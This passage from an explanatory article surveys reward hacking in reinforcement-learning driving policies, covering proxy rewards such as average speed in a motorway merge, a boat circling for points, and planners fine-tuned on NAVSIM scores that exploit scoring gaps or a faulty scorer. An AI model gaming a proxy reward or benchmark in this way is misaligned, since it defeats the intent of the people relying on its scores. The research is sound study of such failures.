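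The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. Under the other definition, whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on the base policy. Suppose training produces the fast policy. If the base was the careful policy, the true return has dropped from 80 to 60, which is reward hacking. If the base was a mediocre driver with a true return of 50, the fast policy is an improvement and doesn't count as hacking, even though the careful policy would have been better.

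The definitions also differ on absurd rewards. A reward that gave points for crashing would be hackable under the 2022 definition, but it wouldn't count as a proxy under the 2024 one. The base-policy definition is closer to the decision engineers usually face, which is whether to replace the driver they already have.

### Three causes of the same bad drive

Bad driving can have causes other than reward hacking. If a car stops at a green light and stays there, the reward may favour stopping, or the car may have failed to learn in training that driving on earns more reward. The car may also have learned to drive on in its training town by relying on something that is missing from the town where it stopped, a failure researchers often call goal misgeneralisation. The car's behaviour looks the same in all three cases.

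| Cause | Return in training, compared with a good drive | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The reward favours stopping | Higher | A different reward |
| Training never found the better behaviour | Lower | More exploration, other settings or a better starting policy |
| The policy relies on a cue that other roads lack | About the same, but lower on the new road | More varied training roads |

Engineers can separate these causes by using the training reward to score a good drive on the same route. If the good drive scores lower than the bad one, longer training will probably make the problem worse. If it scores higher, the reward didn't cause that particular mistake.

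The causes can also combine. Under the Roach reward, agents waited at green lights partly because the reward formula was flawed and partly because they got stuck in that behavior early in training.

### Nine flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tests how reward hacking changes as policies become more capable. It uses four simulated tasks. In the first, a policy controls a few cars among simulated human drivers on a motorway. In the other three, the policy sets the level of social distancing during a COVID outbreak in a population modelled on Austin, Texas; gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes; or plays the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river.

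For these tasks, Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxy rewards. Some gave the right quantities the wrong weights, some replaced one quantity with another, and one measured the right quantity in too small an area. They trained policies on each proxy and scored the policies with the true reward.

| Task and true objective | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
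| Traffic: short journeys, gentle acceleration | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID: health, economy and political cost | Health given too little weight | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
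| Riverraid: points, smooth flying | Smoothness given too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin: low total cost of treatment | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, abruptly in four cases. Pan and colleagues call the abrupt drops phase transitions because the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour at a certain network size. A designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning of them.

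In the insulin case, whether larger networks did better depended on the choice of true reward. They lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $1,350 per hospital visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, the treatment cost more overall, so it counted as a failure for a patient who wanted the cheapest option. Laidlaw and colleagues later reversed the roles in the same simulator, making the patient's health the true reward and using a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin. Driving has similar conflicts, since a passenger in a hurry and a cyclist on the same road would choose different true rewards.

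#### Four kinds of capability

Most of these results come from varying network size. The largest network was between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the task. As networks grew, the proxy reward tended to rise and the true reward tended to fall. Larger networks aren't always more capable, so Pan and colleagues also varied three other factors, each in a single task.

The test of training time used the Riverraid proxy that gave smooth flying too little weight. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but further training on the proxy then lowered the true reward. The table lists this proxy as harmless because the table mainly reflects the tests of network size. A proxy can therefore look safe when designers increase one kind of capability and fail when they increase another.

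The precision of the controls in the traffic task was varied by rounding each acceleration command to the nearest multiple of a fixed amount. A smaller amount gave the policy finer control. As control became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly level while the true reward fell.

An experiment on observation noise used the COVID task. The policy observes only test results, not the number of people infected, so testing more of the population makes its observations less noisy. Again the proxy reward hardly changed, and the true reward fell slightly.

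Going by these last two results, better sensors or finer steering could make a car drive worse without any visible change in its training return.

A strong correlation between the proxy and true rewards didn't rule out reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 episodes per policy, both early in training and at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. It was lower at the later checkpoint but still clearly positive in most cases.

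### The motorway merge

The best-known of these cases takes place where a slip road joins a motorway. The policy controls cars trying to join, and simulated human drivers fill the main road. For each car it controls, the policy receives the position and speed of that car and its nearest neighbours ahead and behind. These values come from the simulator, not from camera images, and the policy controls only acceleration.

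The true reward favours short journeys. The proxy replaces journey time with a seemingly similar measure, the average speed of all vehicles. Policies with small networks learned to join the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road. Traffic on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the average journey became much longer.

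To see why stopping earns more reward, suppose 20 cars are on the motorway, one is waiting to join, and each has to cover one kilometre.

| | The car joins | The car stays on the slip road |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 motorway cars | 22 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the joining car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed of all 21 | 21.9 m/s | 23.8 m/s |
| Total journey time after ten minutes | 959 s | 1,400 s and rising |

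If n cars each gain Δ metres per second when the other car stays put, and that car would have driven at v, stopping raises the average speed whenever

$$n\Delta > v$$

Here the motorway cars gain a total of 60 m/s, while the stopped car loses only 20 m/s. With six cars on the motorway instead of 20, they would gain only 18 m/s, and joining would earn a higher reward than stopping.

However long a stopped car waits, it can lower the average speed only by its own share, while its journey time keeps growing. In this example, the motorway cars save 109 seconds between them, so total journey time improves as long as the joining car finishes its kilometre within 159 seconds. Letting a group of cars pass before joining is good driving by either measure, but the average-speed proxy gives the policy no incentive ever to stop waiting.

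Laidlaw and colleagues studied the same merge and found that average speed correlates well with journey time when all the cars drive like people. People hardly ever park on a slip road, so ordinary traffic contains almost no moments when average speed is a poor guide to journey time. Average speed would therefore have looked like a sensible reward in recordings of human traffic. Pan and colleagues, however, compared whole episodes driven by their own policies and found a negative correlation for this proxy.

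It is less clear how far the result carries over to ordinary driving rewards. This policy earned reward for the speed of everyone on the road, whereas Roach and CaRL earn reward only for their own car, and a car that parks on a slip road earns nothing under CaRL's reward. The example applies most directly to a company or city that wants to manage traffic with a fleet. Stopping is also not a difficult manoeuvre, and the experiment shows that larger networks found it but not why smaller ones missed it.

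### A boat, a finishing line and a traffic jam

In 2016, OpenAI trained a policy on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. As OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* explains, most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The team assumed the score would still reflect racing ability. Instead, the boat went round in circles, hitting the same targets over and over.

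DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as reward shaping that changed which policy was best. With potential-based shaping, the boat would have lost the points as it returned to the start of the circle. The boat had learned to steer well enough to repeat the circuit reliably, so the problem was the reward, not the training.

Rewarding only the final outcome removes the targets but creates a different problem. In *Goal-constrained Sparse Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Driving*, a car in CARLA received one point for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise. It had to pass within a metre of the goal while pointing within 15 degrees of the road's direction. The goal started one metre away and moved a metre farther after each success, up to 100 metres, and a metre closer after each failure. The policy took overhead maps as input, and there was no other traffic.

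The car learned to stay on the road and slow down for bends, with no reward for either. It also broke the rules of the road by moving across it before a turn to take the turn from the inside. The paper calls this driving time-optimised, but the average speed was only 10.5 km/h, just above the 9 km/h needed to cover 100 metres before time ran out. Jaritz and colleagues had wanted their rally car to cut corners similarly. A reward given only for reaching the goal does not distinguish between cutting corners on a closed stage, where it is a skill, and on a public road, where it puts the car in the path of oncoming traffic.

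A third case comes from *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026), which presents a model that generates traffic for testing self-driving cars. The model learned from recordings, not by reinforcement learning, but users can ask for vehicles with a higher return on safety, staying on the road, speed or acceleration. The name "speed" is misleading because that return is a sum of penalties for moving and turning quickly, so a vehicle that doesn't move gets the best possible score.

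| Version, when asked for a higher speed return | Gain in speed return | Vehicles at a standstill | Speed compared with recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, 40,000 training steps | 51.3 | 75.9% | 61% |
| Older safety labels, 200,000 steps | 9.5 | 65.4% | 94% |
| Final version, 200,000 steps | 8.2 | 65.1% | 94.7% |

The early version improved the return about six times as much as the final one, largely by making traffic stall. A user who chose by return alone would have picked the worst of the three versions. Most vehicles stand still in all three, so the drop in speed is a clearer sign of the problem than the share of stationary vehicles.

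The final version also has new safety labels, which cover every vehicle instead of only those close to a hazard. The new labels can't have fixed the stalling, since the version with the older labels stalls only slightly more. Longer training or other changes to the model probably fixed it. Here, the version with more training exploited the measure less, the opposite of the pattern in the motorway merge.

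### Speed and conduct in racing

On an empty track, lap time is a good measure of how fast a policy drives. With opponents, a driver can also gain time by pushing someone off the road or by running into the car ahead to slow down. Racing rules forbid this, but stewards decide who was at fault by looking at the whole incident, and that judgement is hard to write as a formula.

Gran Turismo Sophy is a racing policy that Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) described in *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It received privileged input, including the shape of the track ahead and the positions of nearby cars. Its reward came mostly from progress along the track, with a bonus for overtaking and penalties for leaving the course or hitting a wall. Any collision with another car also incurred a penalty, with further penalties for running into the back of another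 car and for contact that counted as unsporting.

The weights on these terms have to balance the risks of two kinds of bad racing. If the penalty for contact is too small, the agent can earn more reward by barging past other cars. If every touch carries a large penalty, including touches that were the other driver's fault, the safest policy is to keep away from other cars, and the agent will rarely overtake.

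Four Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best players in July 2021, by 70 points to 86, although Sophy had the fastest laps in separate time trials with one car on the track. Being fastest alone on a track therefore isn't enough to win races. Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. The team had enlarged the network, changed the opponents used in training and adjusted some of the rewards before the rematch, so it's unclear how much each change contributed.

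Wurman and colleagues used races, skill tests and human judgement, rather than return, to choose the final policy. Performance kept varying after training had levelled off, so one checkpoint might be slightly better at overtaking than another and slightly worse in a particular bend. They raced the saved checkpoints against other trained policies and discarded the weaker ones on measures such as lap time and collisions. The rest took set tests of skills such as starting well and using another car's slipstream. A committee then studied the scores, watched videos, and ran a tournament between the policies that looked most competitive and best behaved. The last few raced against the game company's test drivers, whose opinions counted towards the final choice.

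The later versions drive from camera images. Vasco and colleagues' policy (2024) beat the best human lap times, but it did so in time trials without opponents, so those times don't measure how it treats other drivers. Lee and colleagues' policy (2025) consistently beats the game's own drivers in full races. This is good evidence of speed and skill in traffic, but not of whether people would enjoy racing against the policy.

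People don't fully agree about conduct either, as the ten people who judged races for Ma and colleagues showed. This is a good reason to use several people at the end, as Wurman and colleagues did.

### Simple rewards that made driving safer

Despite these failures, some of the best evidence suggests that strong optimisation of a simple reward can also make driving safer. CaRL and Gigaflow both used fairly simple rewards and enormous amounts of training to train policies with privileged input, and these policies collided less as training went on.

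Pan and colleagues also tested four proxies that did no harm as networks grew. One rewarded the Riverraid plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score, which players normally raise by shooting things. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. The proxy and the true reward rose together because both depended on flying well. But some policies exploited a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely.

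Whether optimisation improves driving depends largely on whether the reward falls when the policy sacrifices something people value. Under CaRL's reward, a crash ends the car's route early, so a policy can earn more only by crashing less. In the motorway merge, making one driver wait forever raises the reward, so stronger optimisation makes that driver's journey worse.

Some things people value do not affect the reward. Right of way, for example, did not affect it for the policies trained on the map of Tartu. Stronger optimisation then gives a policy no particular incentive to respect such things.

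Simplicity also helps because a reward with fewer terms gives a policy fewer ways to collect reward without driving. The Roach reward includes more guidance than CaRL's, and one part of that guidance let the policy gain reward at red lights. But the goal-only reward was simpler than either, and it led to corner-cutting.

For CaRL, the fall in collisions is stronger evidence of better driving than the rise in driving score. The reward was designed to match that score, but people care about collisions whether or not the benchmark counts them.

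### Staying close to a trusted policy

If a proxy reward works for ordinary driving but fails when a policy behaves strangely, one remedy is to penalise strange behaviour. The designer needs a trusted policy for comparison, which can be mediocre as long as its driving is acceptable.

Pan and colleagues first tried to detect bad policies by comparing how a new policy and a trusted policy would act in the same situations and flagging large differences. On the average-speed version of the merge, the three detectors they reported would rate a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

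Laidlaw and colleagues used the trusted policy during training instead, a method known as regularisation. They compare how often each policy ends up in a given situation and takes a given action, which they call its occupancy measure, μ. The difference between the new policy and the base policy is the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}} - 1\right]$$

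This is zero if the two policies behave identically, and very large if the new policy spends much of its time doing things the base policy almost never does. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that the improvement in true return, measured in standard deviations, is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{improvement in proxy return} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where r is the correlation between the rewards under the base policy, and the improvement in proxy return is also in standard deviations. If the gain in proxy return is larger than the penalty for being different, the true return must have risen too. The closer the correlation is to 1, the further the policy can safely depart from the base.

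Suppose human-like driving involves standing on the slip road 0.1% of the time, all other behaviour counts as a single kind, and r is 0.8. A policy that stands there 0.2% of the time has a χ² of about 0.001 and a penalty of about 0.02 standard deviations. If it stands there half the time, χ² is about 249 and the penalty is about 9.5 standard deviations. A brief pause therefore incurs almost no penalty, while parking there would need an enormous gain in average speed to offset the penalty.

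The guarantee doesn't apply to a policy that does anything the base policy never does. Comparing only the actions in each situation, as is common with language models, gives no such guarantee except in special cases, because small differences in action can add up. A car that presses the throttle slightly less at every step can end up stopped, even though no single choice looks unusual.

Laidlaw and colleagues couldn't calculate χ² directly for a task like this, so they trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever the new policy was easy to recognise. They alternated between training this network and updating the policy with PPO. The next table gives the median true reward in the merge task over five seeds, in thousands. Values closer to zero are better.

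| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Base policy, a model of human driving | −2.28 |
| Average speed, penalty for unusual actions (χ²) | −1.29 |
| Average speed, penalty for unusual situations and actions (χ²) | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Training on the proxy alone gave a result 25 times worse than the base policy's. With the best regularisation, training on the same proxy beat the base policy and achieved about 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward. Penalising only unusual actions worked almost as well in this task. In the COVID and insulin tasks, that penalty did not improve meaningfully on the base policy, while the fuller comparison did.

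These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that gave each method its highest true reward. Designers use a proxy because they can't easily measure the true reward, so they couldn't choose the strength this way. The theory instead suggests a strength of σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. To estimate r, people would have to rate a sample of moments from the base policy's driving.

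The penalty also discourages good behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. If the human drivers in the recordings hardly ever swerved round a fallen load, the penalty would count against a policy that learned to do it well. If the base policy habitually speeds, the penalty encourages the new policy to keep speeding.

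## Training on benchmark scores

For most of the rewards described so far, designers wrote the reward for training and then tested the finished policy on a benchmark. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used a benchmark's score as the reward instead. They started with a camera-based planner already trained to imitate human drivers, then fine-tuned it to raise the score. The planner can drive from the start, so it's unlikely to get stuck on staying parked. The researchers also don't have to design a reward. But a higher score is weaker evidence of better driving when the planner was trained to raise it.

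### Sampling and scoring a group of plans

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers first developed for language models. *FocusDrive* (2026) describes a typical version for driving:

1. The planner receives camera images from one recorded moment and samples a group of planned paths, each a few seconds long.
2. The benchmark's software scores each path, and that score is the path's reward.
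3. The software compares each reward with the average of its group.
4. Training makes the above-average paths more probable and the others less.

For a path with reward r, in a group with average r̄ and standard deviation σ, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma + \delta}$$

where δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The group average does the job of PPO's critic, so there is no second network to train. Many versions keep PPO's clipping and add a penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained planner.

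Each path is in effect an episode with a single decision.

### PDMS and EPDMS

NAVSIM, the benchmark of recorded drives, supplies the most common reward of this kind, the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS). The scorer simulates four seconds of driving, with a controller steering a simple model of the car along the planned path. It then combines five subscores, each between 0 and 1. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, give the formula, which is equivalent to

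$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision, or 0.5 if it hits only a static object.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road.
- EP (ego progress) is the car's progress along the route, divided by its own progress or that of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, whichever is larger.
- TTC (time to collision) falls to 0 if the car comes too close to a collision.
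- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning all stay within fixed limits, and 0 otherwise.

NAVSIM's second version uses the Extended PDM Score (EPDMS). It multiplies by two more factors, for driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC), and replaces the comfort term with three others. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, list the weights:

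$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \times DAC \times DDC \times TLC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

LK is lane keeping. HC applies the comfort limits to the recorded past motion and the planned motion together, and EC checks that two successive plans specify similar motion. Under EPDMS's forgiveness rule, a planner passes any check that the human driver in the recording failed, so it doesn't lose points for crossing a line to get round a broken-down lorry if the human did the same.

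Suppose a car is on an empty two-lane road, where PDM-Closed would cover 30 metres in four seconds. One planned path stays in its lane and covers 24 metres, while another uses the oncoming lane and covers 30. To make up a group, the table also includes a path that stops for no reason after nine metres and one that runs off the road. Subscores unaffected by these differences are all 1, and the scores are out of 100.

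| Planned path | PDMS | Advantage under PDMS | EPDMS | Advantage under EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its lane, 24 m | 91.7 | 0.66 | 93.8 | 1.17 |
| Uses the oncoming lane, 30 m | 100 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Stops in its lane, 9 m | 70.8 | 0.13 | 78.1 | 0.81 |
| Runs off the road | 0 | −1.67 | 0 | −0.99 |

Training on PDMS would favour the path in the oncoming lane most, because the formula has no term for driving direction. EPDMS corrects this by adding one. Under both scores, the pointless stop has a positive advantage because its group contains worse paths.

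Zhu and colleagues found the same gap in real NAVSIM scenes. They made 42 pairs of paths. The two paths in each pair differed in lane position but had nearly the same progress and the same comfort and time-to-collision subscores. The wrong-way paths travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, but the mean PDMS of the two sets differed by only 0.002 points out of 100.

### What the scores leave out

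In NAVSIM's first version, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. If the planned path cuts in just ahead of another car, that car carries on as recorded, so the score can't reflect the hard braking or swerving that would have followed. Wang and colleagues also point out the opposite error, where a planner that keeps well away from everyone scores highly for safety even though it might never find a gap in real traffic.

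According to *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), other vehicles in the second version follow a simple rule for reacting to the car in front. This version also has a second stage, which starts the tested car slightly out of position to see whether it can recover. Rowe and colleagues used this version to test Gigapixel's student. The planner still commits to one path for four seconds, so small errors have little time to build up.

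The comfort term hardly distinguishes between paths. Zhu and colleagues found comfort failures in only 0.14% of nearly 300,000 evaluations. One reason is that the scorer measures the motion of the simulated car, whose controller smooths out much of a jerky plan. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed the paths of DiffusionDriveV2, a planner fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, they removed at least 70% of the wobble in heading, but average PDMS changed by less than one point.

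### Gains in score

*ReCogDrive* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised its camera-driven planner's PDMS by 2.8 points, to 89.6. *CAR-VLA* (2026) reports gains of 3.0 points in PDMS, to 91.1, and 1.8 points in EPDMS, to 90.3. For comparison, *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists a PDMS of 94.8 for the human drivers' recorded paths and 89.1 for PDM-Closed, which has privileged input.

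Zhu and colleagues tested four released planners from several groups before and after fine-tuning: NoRD, Qwen-Drive, and two sizes of ReCogDrive. All four use camera input. NoRD and both ReCogDrive planners trained on PDMS, while Qwen-Drive's reward used slightly different weights and added a term for staying near the human's path.

| Planner | PDMS | Lane keeping | EPDMS, two-stage test |
|---|---|---|---|
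| ReCogDrive, smaller | 86.3 → 90.5 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 27.8 → 27.0 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 86.9 → 90.3 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 26.3 → 25.5 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 30.3 → 30.6 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 17.8 → 25.7 |

PDMS rose in all four cases, but lane keeping, which PDMS doesn't include, got worse in three. On the harder two-stage test, the changes in overall score for those three were too small to distinguish from zero. They left the road less often and made more progress, but their successive plans agreed much less with each other. For the smaller ReCogDrive planner, the share of first-stage scenes in which successive plans agreed closely enough to pass fell from 76% to 33%.

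NoRD improved on nearly every measure. It started with the lowest score, so it had more ordinary mistakes to correct. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving, which may have kept it from finding strange paths, much as Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty does.

A subscore can also rise without an improvement in the behavior it is named for. After fine-tuning, NoRD's progress subscore rose by nine points, although its planned paths became slightly slower and shorter. Progress counts as zero when a car crashes or leaves the road, and NoRD avoided both in 92% of scenes, up from 82%. In the scenes where it avoided both, its progress was practically unchanged.

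### The same planners in closed-loop tests

Zhu and colleagues then had the planners make a new plan every half second, using images rendered from the car's current position. The 288 test scenes came from situations where an earlier planner had failed, and other road users repeated their recorded movements. Each planner drove every scene twice. In one run, a controller steered the simulated car along the plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, called playback, the software set the car's position and speed to exactly those planned for half a second later. The table gives the PDMS for these drives.

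| Planner | With the controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |

With the controller, fine-tuning greatly improved every planner, but with playback it made three of them much worse. Fine-tuning raised the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 26 to 111 under playback, but lowered it from 66 to 27 with the controller.

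Changing how the car executed a single fixed plan barely affected Qwen-Drive's score, so the problem came from repeated planning. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of its plans had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead, but a new plan replaced each one before then. The new plan typically set a higher speed than the previous one had for the same moment, by about 2.2 m/s on average, so the slowdown kept being postponed. With the controller, the average increase was about 0.6 m/s.

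A likely explanation is that fine-tuning produced jerkier plans, which didn't lower the score because the controller smoothed them before scoring. The smaller ReCogDrive planner's peak planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², while the simulated car's rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Zhu and colleagues consider this explanation possible but unproven. Real cars have controllers and can't jump to a planned speed, so the favourable result is probably closer to real driving. But a real car's controller won't match NAVSIM's exactly, and the gain may depend on how similar the two are.

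The trade-off was smaller on the nuPlan benchmark, where planners have privileged input. Reinforcement learning raised the Plan-R1 planner's closed-loop score by 3.4 points in replayed traffic and 6.7 in reactive traffic. Peak jerk also rose in both, but mostly stayed within the limits of the pass-or-fail comfort term.

### Do recorded-scene scores predict closed-loop results?

A score could still be useful for comparing planners even if training on it sometimes goes wrong. Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes. The planners ranked similarly on PDMS and CARLA's driving score, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). Distance from the human's path, an older measure where lower is better, had a correlation of −0.36 with the driving score across seven planners, too weak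 to distinguish from chance.

The rank correlation of 0.90 is high largely because the three weakest planners came last in the same order on both tests. Among the five planners with the highest PDMS, it is only 0.6. Published driving scores also vary by about five points between runs of the same planner, and the eight planners differ in sensors, networks and training data.

SafeDrive's rank changed the most, from third by PDMS to fifth by driving score. It had the best subscores for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which CARLA penalises as driving too slowly. But the driving scores they compared come from a protocol that omits that penalty and allows more time. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than two planners that beat it in CARLA, so caution may not be the reason.

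The comparison also can't show what happens when one planner trains on the score. A measure can rank eight planners well and still fail to detect the changes that fine-tuning makes to each one. *LaWanle* (2026) cites closed-loop tests on 28 kinds of traffic event, where gains on recorded scenes did not reliably lead to gains in the tests. The best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases, against 81% for a rule-based planner.

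### Ratings from people

Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset offers a reward based on human judgement, the rater feedback score. People rated up to three possible paths for each scene. A planner's path earns the rating of the path it matches best if the two are close enough 3 and 5 seconds ahead. The score falls as they get farther apart, but *Poutine* (2025) notes that it never drops below 4. Fine-tuning on this reward with GRPO raised the score of *Poutine*'s camera-driven planner from 7.91 to 7.99.

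Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a larger gain by changing which paths the planner samples. A planner trained to imitate one recorded path per scene tends to sample near-copies of it, and their nearly equal scores give GRPO little training signal. Lu and colleagues trained their planner to take one of eight intents as input, such as turning left, changing lanes or slowing down, and sampled two paths for each, so that each group of 16 paths included different manoeuvres.

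Lu and colleagues trained on 338 recorded sequences and tested on another 100. The test score rose from 7.70 to 8.21. When all 16 paths shared a single intent, the best result was 7.99, and every single-intent version got worse before training ended. In one of them, the training score kept rising while the test score fell. Lu and colleagues call this a sign of reward hacking, though ordinary overfitting to 338 sequences would look the same.

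#### Two exploits and an altered reward

Lu and colleagues identified two ways to exploit the standard score. It checks the path at only two moments, so a car could swerve into the next lane after one second and return by the third without penalty. It also counts only the best match, so the planner can learn to copy whichever well-rated path is easiest to match.

For training, they checked the path at every second from 1 to 5. They also replaced the best match with a weighted sum over all the rated paths:

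$$\tilde{R}_a = \sum_p \frac{e^{\tau y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\tau y_q}}\; y_p\, d_{p,a}$$

Here y is a path's rating, and d measures how closely the planner matches that path at moment a, with 1 for a match and values closer to 0 for worse matches. The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour high ratings. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the planner can't change them by moving closer to one path.

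Suppose three paths have ratings of 9, 8 and 5, and τ is 0.3. Under the standard score, copying the first path earns 9 and copying the second earns 8. Under the altered reward, copying them earns about 4.4 and 2.9, if the paths are too far apart for partial matches. The easier second path then earns about 66% as much as the best one, down from 89%.

The table gives the highest score each reward reached on the 100 test sequences. The test always used the standard score.

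| Training reward | Test score |
|---|---|
| Standard score | 7.990 |
| Five moments, best match | 7.965 |
| Two moments, weighted sum (τ = 1) | 8.147 |
| Five moments, weighted sum (τ = 1) | 8.130 |
| Five moments, weighted sum (τ = 0.5) | 8.097 |
| Five moments, weighted sum (τ = 0.3) | 8.211 |

Training on the standard score improved the planner, and the best altered reward added another 0.22 points. The weighted sum seems to account for the gain. Checking more moments in the reward slightly lowered the test score, but that score checks only two moments, so it can't show whether the planner stopped swerving between them. Lu and colleagues also used the same 100 sequences to pick the best checkpoint, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

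The score is a proxy for human opinion, but no one rates the planner's own path. People rated other paths in advance, and the software measures how close the planner's path is to those. The test used recorded scenes, so it doesn't show how the planner would drive in a closed loop.

### A blind driver that outscored people

Using a score as a reward also means relying on the software that calculates it. *CLOVER* (2026) reports that its planner has an EPDMS of 90.4 with the current NAVSIM code and 87.2 with the original code, which predates a correction to the forgiveness rule. This 3.2-point difference is larger than the 1.8 points that reinforcement learning added in *CAR-VLA*.

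*When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious problem in one documented software configuration of NAVSIM's second version. On 12,146 test scenes, a driver that goes straight ahead and receives no information about other road users scored 79.6, while the human drivers' recorded paths scored 74.0 and PDM-Closed scored 67.1.

The fault lies in how the scorer prepares a path for simulation. It discards the planned speeds and recalculates them from the positions by solving a set of linear equations with the pseudoinverse, a standard numerical method. With the older numerical libraries in this configuration, the method could return very wrong answers. For one saved set of equations, it gave a starting speed of −491 m/s instead of about 12.5 m/s. The simulated car then ended up kilometres from the road.

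The human's path went through the same calculation and failed in the same way. Under the forgiveness rule, the human's apparent failures excused the planner's, so almost every path passed the checks for staying on the road, driving in the right direction and keeping to the lane. The collision checks also had less effect, because a car placed kilometres away rarely collides with other road users.

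Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by changing one part at a time. With the forgiveness rule off, the blind driver, the human paths and PDM-Closed all scored close to zero, which exposed the fault. When they bypassed the faulty calculation and took both the planner's and the human's speeds directly from the positions, the blind driver scored 13.3 and the human paths 88.9. On a smaller set of 450 scenes, the human paths also scored higher than the blind driver when only the equation solver was replaced and the forgiveness rule was still on.

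It isn't clear how many published scores this fault affected, because papers rarely list the numerical libraries they used. At least one score was probably unaffected. When Wei and colleagues rescored a planner's published paths, they got 41.7 with newer libraries, which matched the reported result, and 0 with the affected ones.

The audit did not train a policy on the score, so what it implies about reward is an inference. If engineers used the affected configuration for GRPO, nearly every path in a group would pass the road and lane checks, including any that ran off the road. The advantages would then depend on the remaining subscores, which would be calculated for a car that might be kilometres from the scene. Reward could rise during training without the planner learning to stay on the road. Engineers can check for this before training by scoring a blind driver and the human recordings,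 and confirming that the recordings score higher.

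## Measuring safety and skill apart from reward

Engineers who judge a policy by its return are using the formula that trained it, so they miss anything the formula leaves out. In 2018, Wang and colleagues wrote that their lane-changing policy was safe, comfortable and efficient "as defined in the reward function", but the reward function had no term for collisions. To find out whether a policy is safe in the ordinary sense, engineers need separate records of what happened on each drive.

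### What to record

| Measure | What it adds to return |
|---|---|
| Collisions per kilometre, by type | Separates hitting a pedestrian from scraping a kerb, and hitting a car from being hit by one |
| Route completion | Shows whether the car avoided collisions by hardly driving |
| Rule violations | Catches unlawful driving that happened to cause no crash |
| Near misses | Provides data before there are enough collisions to count |
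| Peak braking, jerk and steering changes | Shows discomfort and late reactions |
| The same measures on unseen roads | Shows how far the skill depends on the training roads |

The type of collision matters because a policy's weaknesses can differ between tests. CaRL rarely hit pedestrians in CARLA, but Jaeger and colleagues found that it had particular trouble with them in nuPlan.

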